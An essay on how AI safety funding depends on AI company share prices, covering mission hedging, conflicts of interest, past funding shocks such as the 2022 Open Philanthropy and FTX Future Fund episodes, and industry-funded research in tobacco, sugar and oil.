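AI safety funders may have a reason to keep their AI shares despite these risks. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017), by an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposes mission hedging, which means holding extra shares in the firms whose success makes a charity's problem worse, so that the charity has more money when need is greatest. A charity that fights lung cancer would buy tobacco shares. If smoking rose and tobacco shares rose with it, the charity could spend more on helping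 people quit. Charities usually instead avoid the shares of firms they object to or ignore the firms' conduct when they invest.

In the model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then some event changes both their value and the amount of harm in the world. The foundation spends what it has to reduce the harm. Moving a little money from asset B to asset A changes the good it can expect to do by:

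E[v] × E[r(A) − r(B)] + (β(A) − β(B)) × Cov(v, m) + Cov(v, ε(A) − ε(B))

Here v is the good that one extra dollar does, r is an asset's return, and m is the stock market's return above that of a safe investment. β measures how strongly an asset moves with the market, and ε is the part of its return specific to the firm. E is the average over possible futures, and Cov (covariance) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

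The first term in the expression is the ordinary reason to buy A, a higher expected return. The next is the effect of taking on more market risk. The final term contains the firm-specific risk, which an ordinary investor gets rid of by spreading money over many firms, but Roth Tran shows that a foundation can benefit from some of it. The final term is positive if tobacco shares do unusually well when smoking is rising and a dollar spent against smoking does more good at such times.

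The same reasoning might apply to AI. When AI companies do well, their systems are probably improving fast, and there may be less time to make them safe. If AI shares double, the example foundation ends up $3 billion richer than its twin that sold half its AI shares, and if they fall by 70%, it ends up $2.1 billion poorer. If the chance of such a crash is 59% and the only other outcome is a doubling, the gain and loss roughly cancel out on average, so keeping the shares is better only if a dollar does more good in the boom than in the crash.

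Todd, who favours AI shares as an investment, also argues that if AI transforms the economy, AI companies might grow from 5% of a stock index to 50%, beating the index about tenfold. A donor who held the index would miss 90% of the possible gains in the future where the money could matter most. This argument depends on the 5% starting share. If AI companies start at 25% of the index and grow to 50%, they beat it only twofold.

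Roth Tran thinks selling can still be right if the firm's expected returns are poor, if donors would leave in disgust or if the investment helps the firm do more harm. She finds the last effect small unless investors move a huge amount of money together, but her evidence mostly concerns shares that investors buy from one another. Moskovitz and Tallinn instead put money directly into Anthropic's 2021 funding round, which gave a young company cash to spend.

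### When AI shares are a poor hedge

Mission hedging works only if the shares rise and fall with the danger. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (Dickens, 2022) found only a weak connection for AI. An index of chipmakers' shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI's scores on standard tests, hardly better than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. (A correlation of 0 means no linear connection, and 1 means moving in perfect step.) Dickens judged that a simple basket of AI shares would reach 0.3 at best, enough to account for only about 9% of the variation in AI progress. In most of the cases he tried, a well-diversified portfolio that used some borrowed money did better than mission hedging.

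Those figures predate the AI boom. In 2022, AI was a small part of Google's business, and few companies worked only on AI. Anthropic's shares must track AI progress more closely than a chip index did then. But they rose by more than 60% in about a week between late November and early December 2026, and presumably AI did not become 60% more capable or more dangerous in that time.

Dickens's result also depends on an assumption about how the value of money changes with AI progress, for which he admits he had no strong basis. He mostly assumed that faster progress makes each dollar more valuable. Very fast progress could instead make each dollar less valuable by leaving too little time for any amount of research to help.

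The most worrying case is a crash that leaves dangerous models in use. Trained models would still exist after share prices fell, and those already released for download could not be recalled. Todd notes that AI shares could crash while the technology kept improving, for instance because businesses adopted it slowly or because interest rates rose. He thought a 50% fall might make his forecast for transformative AI a couple of years later but would hardly change his view of how much money AI safety should get. If he is right, the need for the example foundation's grants would stay almost the same while its budget fell by 42%.

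Some crashes could increase the need for safety funding. A short forum post, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that donations matter most in the futures where advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in those same futures. (EA is effective altruism.) For example, a serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI, leaving funders short of money when safety researchers were in great demand. The post also gives the obvious reply, that falling AI shares most likely mean the technology is less powerful than investors hoped. In that case the hedge works as intended, because the money and the danger shrink together.

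So the cause of a crash matters more than its size. AI shares are a reasonable hedge against technical progress that is slower or faster than expected, but a bad one against high interest rates, a debt crisis, a price war between AI companies or a disaster.

Mission hedging also becomes a problem when many funders do it in the same way. An extra dollar may go to a fairly weak project in a boom, when they all have plenty of money, but could save a strong one in a crash, when they all cut back. Roth Tran's model covers a single foundation, and mission hedging might make sense for a lone donor in a field with steady funding. But AI safety already gets most of its philanthropic money from people with AI or technology wealth, so a large donor with no AI shares would probably help the field as a whole more than another one with many.

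### The conflict of interest in the hedge

Holding AI shares as a hedge also gives a funder a reason to go easy on AI companies. Roth Tran says in a footnote that staff might fight a firm less hard if the endowment that pays their salaries depends heavily on that firm.

In the comments on Todd's post, Greg Colbourn, who argues for selling, described a hypothetical donor who would support a pause in AI development but would first like to see Anthropic stock rise another tenfold. Another commenter suggested holding the shares in a charitable account so that the donor couldn't profit personally. Colbourn replied that this doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since a person may very much want to be able to give away a billion dollars. Todd shared the concern about bias and credibility but thought the financial cost of selling was greater.

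In the example, a 10% fall in AI shares reduces the foundation's assets by $600 million and, at a fixed 5% rate, its grants by $30 million a year. Suppose the foundation is considering a $5 million grant for a campaign to slow AI development that has a 1% chance of causing such a fall. The expected loss in assets is $6 million, which is more than the grant. The conflict of interest is therefore much more serious for campaigns, lawsuits and investigations meant to change what AI companies can do than for ordinary research papers.

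Roth Tran suggests indirect ways to keep part of the hedge, such as buying shares in a related business or using stock options. An AI safety funder could own shares in chipmakers or electricity suppliers instead of the company whose models its grantees test. That would ease the conflict over one company's test results, but a general slowdown in AI would hurt the chipmakers too. A public schedule for selling the shares would also help, because the funder could no longer put off a sale in the hope of a higher price.

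### Giving before the windfall

The prospect of new money can change the value of a donation long before any shares are sold. In December 2025, almost a year before Anthropic's listing, Jeff Kaufman, a donor who usually gives away half his income, argued that like-minded donors should give sooner. He imagined a charity that expects $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's money this year but only 1% next year. Early money can also pay for the hiring and management that the charity might need to use $10 million well.

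The argument depends on the $10 million arriving. Suppose an extra dollar does twice as much good when the charity has half as much money. If next year's income might be either $10 million or, after a crash, $500,000, then giving now is better as long as the chance of a crash is below about 47%. If the worst case is that income stays at $1 million, waiting is never better. Kaufman's advice therefore holds even with considerable doubt about AI valuations, but not if donors strongly expect funding to collapse.

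A smoothing formula accounts for a foundation's own assets but not for how much other donors are about to give. A foundation that expects Anthropic's staff to give heavily from mid-2027 has a reason to spend more than its formula allows before then, and perhaps less afterwards.

The charity takes on a different risk if it treats the forecast as income. If it hires ten people this year because it expects $10 million next year, a fall in the price of the donor's shares could force it to make them redundant. A donor can guard against this by giving early and letting the charity save part of the gift. The charity can then spend the savings on growth if the expected money arrives, or use them to pay existing staff while it looks for other funders.

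## What happened to safety money in past downturns and booms

American foundations went through two severe market falls when AI safety still had little funding. Both times, they cut their grants by much less than their assets had fallen. *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (Lawrence and Mukai, 2010) gives totals for more than 75,000 US foundations. The table combines these totals with later revisions.

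| Year | Assets | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $486bn | $27.6bn |
| 2001 | $467bn | $30.5bn |
| 2002 | $435bn | $30.4bn |
| 2003 | $477bn | $30.3bn |
| 2007 | $682bn | $44.4bn |
| 2008 | $565bn | $46.8bn |
| 2009 | $583bn | about $46bn |
| 2010 | about $615bn | $45.7bn |

When the technology bubble burst, foundation assets fell by 10% over two years. Grants rose by 10% in 2001, then fell by less than 1% a year in 2002 and 2003. During the financial crisis, assets fell by 17% in 2008 alone. Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) describes the 2010 grant total as virtually unchanged from 2009 and about 2% below the 2008 record, which implies that grants fell by only about 2% in 2009. Lawrence and Mukai had first estimated a fall of 8.4%, which would have been the largest on record.

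This is partly because many foundations base their budgets on their average assets over several years, which works like the smoothing rule. Nearly two in five of those surveyed in late 2009 also drew on their endowments to maintain grants, and more than two thirds cut their own operating costs. Independent foundations, which by law must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, gave an estimated 6.8% of their end-2008 assets in 2009, or a little over 7% using revised figures.

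Cuts to grants came later and lasted longer than these totals suggest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Forecast for Major Funds* tracks 31 large foundations, with all figures in 2014 dollars. Their assets fell by 27% in 2008. Their grants fell from $7.9 billion that year to $7.0 billion in 2010, and were still only $7.8 billion in 2014. A group that kept its grants through 2009 could therefore still lose them in 2010. Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Lost Ground to Inflation in 2011* (2012) reports that grants from all foundations passed their 2008 peak in 2011, but only before adjusting for inflation.

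National totals also average over many kinds of wealth, while AI safety's funders hold only a few. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation may be a closer match, because it had most of its money in Hewlett-Packard and a company split off from it. It had about $13 billion at the end of 1999. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2002 Foundation Giving* (2002) puts its assets at $6.2 billion in 2001. The foundation then cut its grants sharply and laid off staff, while total foundation giving hardly changed.

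### Universities cut more than their own rules required

*How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) studied about 200 American research universities between 1986 and 2009. It compared universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, so that a weak local economy or a change in state funding couldn't explain the results.

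University endowments that lost 10% paid out 8–11% less that year than they otherwise would have, while a 10% gain raised payouts by 3% at most. Most of the universities had promised to spend a percentage of their average assets over past years, and under such a rule a loss shouldn't affect the same year's payout. Brown and colleagues knew the exact rule for 69 endowments. When one of these lost a sum equal to 10% of its university's annual budget, its payout rate was about half a percentage point below what the rule prescribed, or roughly a tenth of the typical rate of around 5%.

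They call this endowment hoarding, meaning that university leaders care about the size of the fund for its own sake. In support, they found that losses significantly affected the payout rate only at universities whose endowment was within 10% of its size when the current president took office. Legal limits on spending from gifts that had lost value didn't explain the pattern.

After an endowment loss equal to 10% of its annual budget, a university had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track academics in the same year than similar universities, and a further 6.1% fewer the next. Cuts to secretaries and maintenance workers were similar, but the number of administrators didn't change. NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), a summary of the study, adds that universities with money in assets that are hard to sell made larger cuts. This matters for any funder whose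 main asset is stock under a lockup.

These percentages are consistent with the mild falls in foundation giving, because the university study measures how much worse one institution did than its peers, which leaves out any fall common to all of them. But the study does show that a spending rule protects grantees less than it seems to, because the people in charge can override it when grantees most need it. A donor like Dustin Moskovitz, who wants to give nearly everything away, has less reason to hoard than a university president, and 2022 was a test of whether he would.

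### Open Philanthropy in 2022

Meta's share price fell by 64% in 2022. Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded after Facebook, fell by more than 80%. The money available to Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had fallen by about 40% by July and by almost half by the end of the year.

Open Philanthropy's grants still rose, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It had planned to double its grants in 2022 and triple them by 2025, but it fell about $150 million short of doubling and abandoned definite targets for 2024 and 2025.

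Nearly all of that shortfall came from Open Philanthropy's decision in July to give $350 million to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. The $350 million was still $50 million more than the year before. AI safety funding, by contrast, seems to have grown roughly as planned.

Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain why some causes lose more funding than others. Open Philanthropy tries to make every grant that does more good per dollar than a set bar, and it has to raise the bar when it has less money. The bar is measured in units of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

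In their example, the first $10 million for a charity that distributes bednets might do 1,100 times as much good as that, and the next $10 million 1,000 times as much, because the charity can move on to another area. A charity that researches malaria treatments might do 2,000 times as much good with its first $10 million but only 500 times as much with the next, because few specialists are left to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bednet charity loses its second $10 million and the research charity loses nothing.

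AI safety was more like the research charity at the time. Berger writes that the number and size of good projects, more than money, had limited spending on Open Philanthropy's "longtermist" causes, meaning AI risk, pandemics and other work to protect the long-run future. These causes had received about 30% of its funding. A funder short of good projects can lose a lot of wealth before it has to turn one down.

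It also helped that Open Philanthropy had been spending well below its means. Berger and Favaloro's rough model suggested giving away 8–10% of the remaining assets each year, at least for causes such as global health, and they expected the share to rise in 2022. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* also found little correlation between the organisation's spending and estimates of Moskovitz's wealth. This is weak evidence of stability, because spending was climbing from a low base throughout the period and would have risen whatever the market did. A funder already giving as much as it can afford wouldn't have that room to increase its spending.

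GiveWell's funding rose by less than it had planned for. In its *Organizational Updates* (2022), GiveWell cut its fundraising forecast for that year from $700–800 million to $500–600 million and blamed technology shares and cryptocurrency prices. The following spring, GiveWell (2023) expected Open Philanthropy's support to taper off from the 2022 level and was trying to raise $500 million a year from other donors by 2025. Berger felt partly responsible for GiveWell's funding gap because he thought some other donors had held back after hearing that Open Philanthropy planned to give $500 million, part of which didn't come.

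Other technology donors had concentrated holdings. Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Sciences now funds some AI safety work, had two foundations that held almost $4 billion, 56% of it in Alphabet stock when they last reported. Alphabet's shares fell by about 38% in 2022. On those figures, the fall would have cost the foundations around a fifth of their assets, not counting changes in their other investments.

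### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of a foundation that Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues financed from FTX, their cryptocurrency exchange. Its main priorities included reducing risks from AI and pandemics. It opened in February 2022 and said it would give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had agreed to 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September the total was about $160 million.

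FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had been using its customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing, saying they could no longer process grants and that many promised grants would probably go unpaid.

The $160 million was a total of commitments, and many grantees expected their money in instalments. How much of it arrived is harder to say, but some payments became public because of what happened to them next:

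- Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed in 2023 to hand over about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX entities in 2022.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. FTX's new managers went to court in 2023 for records of what it had done with the money.
- The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, said soon after the collapse that it would return its $1.25 million grant, most of which it hadn't spent.

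In the US, a bankruptcy trustee can reclaim gifts that a company made while it couldn't cover its debts, usually going back two years and sometimes further under state law. Having acted honestly gives a charity little protection, because it usually can't argue, as a supplier could, that it gave the company something of equal value in return.

A fall in share prices doesn't give anyone a claim to grant money already paid. Suppose a group wins a grant of $3 million over three years and has spent the first $1 million on salaries. If the donor's shares then halve in value, the group keeps what it has received but may have trouble getting a renewal. If the donor turns out to be a fraud, the group loses the remaining $2 million and may also have to repay the $1 million it has spent.

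Jeff Kaufman, the donor who argued for giving before the Anthropic windfall, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that Anthropic's staff had made from legitimately earned shares. That is right in the ordinary case, but the legal test is often whether the donor was insolvent, which can happen without fraud. An employee who borrowed heavily against Anthropic stock and then gave money away could leave a charity exposed to clawbacks, as could an AI company that made large grants while sliding into bankruptcy.

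The collapse also hurt groups that had never taken FTX's money. Open Philanthropy started a programme for affected Future Fund grantees, but it now had far more applicants for much the same budget. In November it paused most new commitments in AI risk, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism community-building, except for urgent ones and those needed to avoid serious disruption to its main grantees.

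To set a new bar for funding, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, together with some made by FTX-linked funders. They then worked out how far down the list they could fund without running out of money in less than about 20 years. Roughly 40% of their own past grants, by value, would still have qualified outright, and another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy's best guess was that 55% would have passed, but it expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. An existing grantee could therefore lose its funding while its funder's budget was growing, because another funder had disappeared.

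The effects of the two shocks are hard to separate. Meta's shares hit their low for the year in the same month that FTX failed, and Coefficient Giving later listed both among the main challenges of the period. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which made AI risk seem more urgent to donors just as the money ran short. Then the market recovered. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's assets regained half of their losses, reaching about three quarters of their peak.

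This is the only broad downturn since AI safety philanthropy grew to a significant size, and it was short, so nobody has seen what its funders do in the third year of a slump. Nor has there been a crash that began with AI companies and also made the public lose interest in AI.

### What became of FTX's Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. The stake, about 8% of Anthropic by early 2024, belonged to the bankrupt business, so it went towards repaying customers and other creditors, and the Future Fund's grantees had no claim on it.

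The FTX estate sold roughly two thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi investment company as the largest buyer. It sold the rest within a few months for about $450 million. The two sales together brought in more than two and a half times what Alameda had paid, and the money helped repay FTX's customers the November 2022 dollar value of their accounts.

The buyers did far better than the estate. Later funding rounds would have diluted the stake, but even 3% of Anthropic was worth about $61 billion at the early December 2026 price of $120 a share. The estate had good reason to sell because customers were waiting for their money and shares in a private company are risky. The episode shows a risk of mission hedging for AI safety funders, who can pick the right company and still gain nothing if debts force them to sell too early.

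### Cuts to company teams

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so changes in their own safety teams are harder to track than changes in grants. Most of the known cuts in 2022 and 2023 were to ethics teams, which worked more on problems like bias and harmful products than on loss of control over advanced AI.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people, in September 2022. Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics group that November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team. That team once had about 30 people, but a reorganisation the previous autumn had cut it to seven. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules.

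Technology shares had fallen and all three companies were cutting jobs, but each could still afford the few million dollars these teams cost. Microsoft was highly profitable and had just announced an investment in OpenAI reportedly worth $10 billion. At Twitter, the change of owner explains the cuts at least as well as the fall in value. The downturn probably prompted managers to decide which teams they could do without, and these teams had few defenders.

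OpenAI's case is even harder to blame on a shortage of money. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. The team never received even that amount, according to a Fortune report based on people who knew its work, and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

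Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups, so some of their work continued.

OpenAI's valuation rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to more than $80 billion in a share sale by early 2024, and to $157 billion by October 2024. The Superalignment team had trouble despite this growth, apparently because it had to compete for chips inside the company. When AI products are selling well, the chips a safety team wants could also serve customers or train the next model, so a boom can make safety research more expensive for the company that hosts it.

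Four teams at four companies are too few to support a general rule, and these cases come from news reports, which are more likely to cover a team's closure than its growth. They still show that a company team can lose its resources in a good year as well as a bad one. An outside group with a signed grant is less exposed to a company's decision to cut resources.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown very fast in the current boom. The main grantmakers expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Such a steep rise looked unlikely in March 2025, when Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had in mind.

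A shortage of grantmakers limited the growth in funding at first. Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. In November 2025 it still had only three people investigating grants, or one for roughly every $47 million granted that year. Longview, which advises other large donors, had six AI grantmakers. One of Coefficient's grantmakers judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same while the total granted more than tripled.

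That is encouraging for the field now, but it means a crash might cut more grants. If a funder can spend another $100 million almost as well as the last, many grants must be close in quality, so a small rise in the funding bar could rule out a lot of them at once. In Berger and Favaloro's terms, AI safety has become more like the bednet charity. It was fairly well protected in 2022 because there were so few good projects to fund, and it has lost some of that protection as it has grown.

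Smaller funds have been changing too. EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, decided to close its Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to AI safety researchers. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about three quarters of the remaining $3.7 million or so will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the new Lightcone Commons, and the rest will start a new fund for AI safety. These sums are tiny by 2026 standards, but individual researchers will have to persuade new people, and a large grantmaker may not have time to look at a $50,000 request.

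Some AI safety planning depends on money that hasn't arrived. In spring 2026, when Anthropic's listing was still uncertain, people in the field were urging others to become grantmakers or set up advisory groups for the company's newly rich staff. One Anthropic employee warned people not to assume the listing would happen when making career decisions that would be hard to reverse. Another commenter recalled that in 2022 people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety groups, expecting Future Fund money, and then had to compete for much less funding.

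Anthropic did list, so that bet paid off, but the donors may still be slow to give. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers. Employees who think the shares are still undervalued have a reason to delay selling them, and perhaps donating them, for as long as the boom lasts.

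## What internal documents show about tobacco, sugar and oil research

Changes in grant budgets can't show whether funders also influence the research they pay for. The best evidence of what funders have wanted from research comes from letters and memos they never expected outsiders to read. Cigarette makers left by far the largest collection of these documents, and lawsuits made most of it public.

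### How the tobacco files became public

The first big leak came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In 1994 someone anonymously mailed a set of the copies to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, and Glantz's team described them in a medical journal the next year. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research on internal tobacco documents to 1995 and credits it with changing the attitudes of health campaigners and officials, who had often treated the companies as partners.

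Lawsuits made far more documents public. American courts make each side hand over relevant records before a trial, and Minnesota obtained tens of millions of pages this way when it sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies tried to withhold many documents as confidential exchanges with their lawyers, but in 1998 a judge ordered them to release about 39,000 of these. The companies settled that May and agreed to keep the collection public. Most of it is now searchable online.

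A wider settlement with most other states followed later that year. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, it dissolved three industry bodies, including the council that had paid for much of the industry's outside research. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette companies had formed an illegal "enterprise" that was likely to continue.

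### The Frank Statement and the research council

By the end of 1953, studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, and scientists had produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. The heads of the biggest American tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. They could fund researchers who doubted the link with disease to keep a controversy going.

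On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies ran an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they put people's health above "every other consideration in our business" and believed their products were not harmful. They also promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge and independent scientists to advise.

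The companies did much of what they had promised. The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, appointed a well-known geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, as its scientific director. A board of academics reviewed grant applications, and the council awarded hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades.

But a large part of the money went to research on heredity, viruses and the basic biology of cancer, and much less went to research on whether cigarettes cause disease. In a 1989 survey by Michael Cummings and colleagues, more than 90% of scientists with council grants agreed that smoking causes serious and often fatal illness. Only about one in six said their council-funded work was related to smoking and health. Most of them could do honest research and publish it freely, while the companies cited their grants as evidence that the cause of lung cancer was still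 unsettled.

Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote privately in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In a 1969 memo, the company described its strategy with the words "Doubt is our product".

### Research that lawyers chose

From the mid-1960s the companies also paid for "special projects", which their lawyers selected without needing approval from the council's scientific board. The lawyers looked for findings that would help in court and scientists who might make good witnesses. A project could therefore carry the council's respectable name even though no scientific panel had judged it worth doing.

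Lawyers also helped decide who could see the companies' own research. If a study passed through a law firm, the company could try to keep it out of court by claiming it was legal advice. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer suggested labelling certain scientific papers "deadwood" and removing them from the company's files. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of the industry's dealings with an American scientific panel, notes that the extent of the lawyers' role became clearer only after the panel's 2001 report. The panel had therefore judged the industry's science without knowing how it had come about.

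### What the sugar industry paid Harvard for

In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015).

The same three researchers published the best-known sugar case in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2016. No lawsuit had opened the sugar industry's files, so they worked from letters that scientists had left to university archives. In the mid-1960s, when some studies were linking sugar with heart disease, the foundation agreed to pay Harvard nutritionists $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 money) to review the evidence.

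John Hickson, the foundation's vice president, told the scientists that he was particularly interested in claims that sugar caused harm usually blamed on fat. He sent them articles and saw drafts. Mark Hegsted, of the Harvard team, replied that they understood this interest and would cover it "as well as we can". Hickson wrote to Hegsted that the outcome was "quite what we had in mind", according to Pacific Standard's *The Scientific Paper a Sugar Industry Group Commissioned for $50,000*.

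The New England Journal of Medicine published the review in two parts in 1967. The Harvard team concluded that people could prevent heart disease with one kind of dietary change, eating less cholesterol and replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. They didn't mention the foundation's payment. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz argue that the reviewers also held studies linking heart disease to sugar to a stricter standard than studies linking it to fat. The Sugar Association, the industry's current trade group, has said that the foundation should have been more open about its research.

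*Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, by the historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), argues that the documents prove much less, because such payments were normal at the time. Food companies funded a great deal of nutrition research in the 1960s, including work by scientists who blamed sugar, and journals didn't require authors to disclose the funding. According to a press release about the article (CUNY SPH, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat*, 2018), Hegsted's group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry heard about the findings and then paid Hegsted's group to review the literature and develop the group's own theories.

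The Harvard scientists gave very bad news to the dairy industry, which also sponsored them, and this is hard to explain if they simply wrote what their sponsors wanted. The American Heart Association had already told Americans to limit saturated fat, and few experts then thought sugar was a major cause of heart disease.

*The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz, 2018) replied that the scientists' earlier beliefs had no bearing on whether the review was biased, and that scientists in any period should apply objective criteria to evidence. The team also denied having concluded that the review shaped dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that the team had made bolder claims to journalists, for example that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They added that nobody had shown that the review would have been different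 without the money.

The historians are right on that last point, and letters like these could hardly settle it. But both sides may be describing the same thing, because a trade group doesn't have to change anyone's mind if it can find respected scientists who already hold a convenient view and pay them to present it in a leading journal. The Harvard team may have believed everything it wrote, but the journal's readers couldn't have known who had asked for the review or why.

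The relationship also began long before the 1960s. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) reports undisclosed sugar industry funding from 1944 for Fredrick Stare, who headed Harvard's nutrition department and co-wrote the review. The industry was therefore paying a scientist it already knew well, but it's unclear whether its earlier grants influenced his views or were given because of them.

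### Exxon's accurate projections

Exxon's scientists, by contrast, did good research on an inconvenient question and published some of it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how well the company's forecasts had turned out. They found 16 temperature projections, dated between 1977 and 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics, and the other four were taken from outside work.

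The first test compared each projection's warming per decade with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. A projection passed if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference, and ten of the 16 did. Some forecasts may have failed because they assumed the wrong amount of carbon dioxide in the air, even if they were right about how the climate responds to it. To allow for this, Supran and colleagues also compared the warming that each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

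warming per doubling = 3.7 × temperature change ÷ change in trapped heat

Trapped heat is measured in watts per square metre, and doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide adds 3.7. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test. The published accuracy range of 63–83% also includes counts that treat several scenarios from one graph as a single projection.

A vague forecast passes such tests more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues' "skill scores" are a useful check:

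skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no warming)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's models averaged 72% on the first test and 75% on the second, while 18 academic and government projections from the same era averaged 69% on both. The company's best model, from 1985, scored 99% on the first test. Its earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero on the second.

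The company's public statements were often very different from this research, as the table shows.

| Subject | Company scientists' work | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Models from the 1980s onwards mostly matched later warming | 1999: the chief executive called climate models "completely unproven" |
| More carbon dioxide | 1982: 600 parts per million would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450 | 2015: his successor said nobody really knew the difference in effect |
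| When human-caused warming would be detectable | 1979–85: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainty still limited judgements about the human role |
| A new ice age | 1977: carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than in at least 150,000 years | 2001: a press release recalled 1970s fears of global cooling |

This was partly deliberate. A 1988 internal memo set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Company scientists reported about as much uncertainty as outside academics did, but they never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

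Exxon spokesman Todd Spitler replied that the company's understanding had developed along with the wider scientific community's. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that its research led to more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed, and that people who say "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". Much of this is compatible with the findings of Supran and colleagues, who also concluded that Exxon's scientists knew about as much as other scientists. Exxon's publication record also weakens the charge of secrecy, since five of the 12 documents that contained the projections were peer-reviewed papers, the earliest from 1985.

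The chief executive also couldn't have known in 1999 how well the forecasts would match temperatures in 2019, but he could have known that his own scientists' models agreed with independent ones and that all of them predicted warming. Spitler's answer doesn't explain why the company dismissed a method that its own researchers were using successfully.

Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide for Exxon in the late 1970s, says the company never tried to steer his team's research. In Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, he describes good science and a "corporate board not listening". If he is right, an audit of his laboratory would have found nothing wrong, because Exxon distorted the science later, in speeches and advertisements.

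Supran and colleagues have interests of their own. Two of them have given expert help to people suing oil companies, and a law firm in such cases paid Naomi Oreskes for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017. Exxon has called this a "blatant conflict of interest". These ties are a reason to check the work, which is fairly easy because the original graphs and temperature records are public. They matter more for the choice of quotations, because readers can't easily tell how typical those are of everything the company said.

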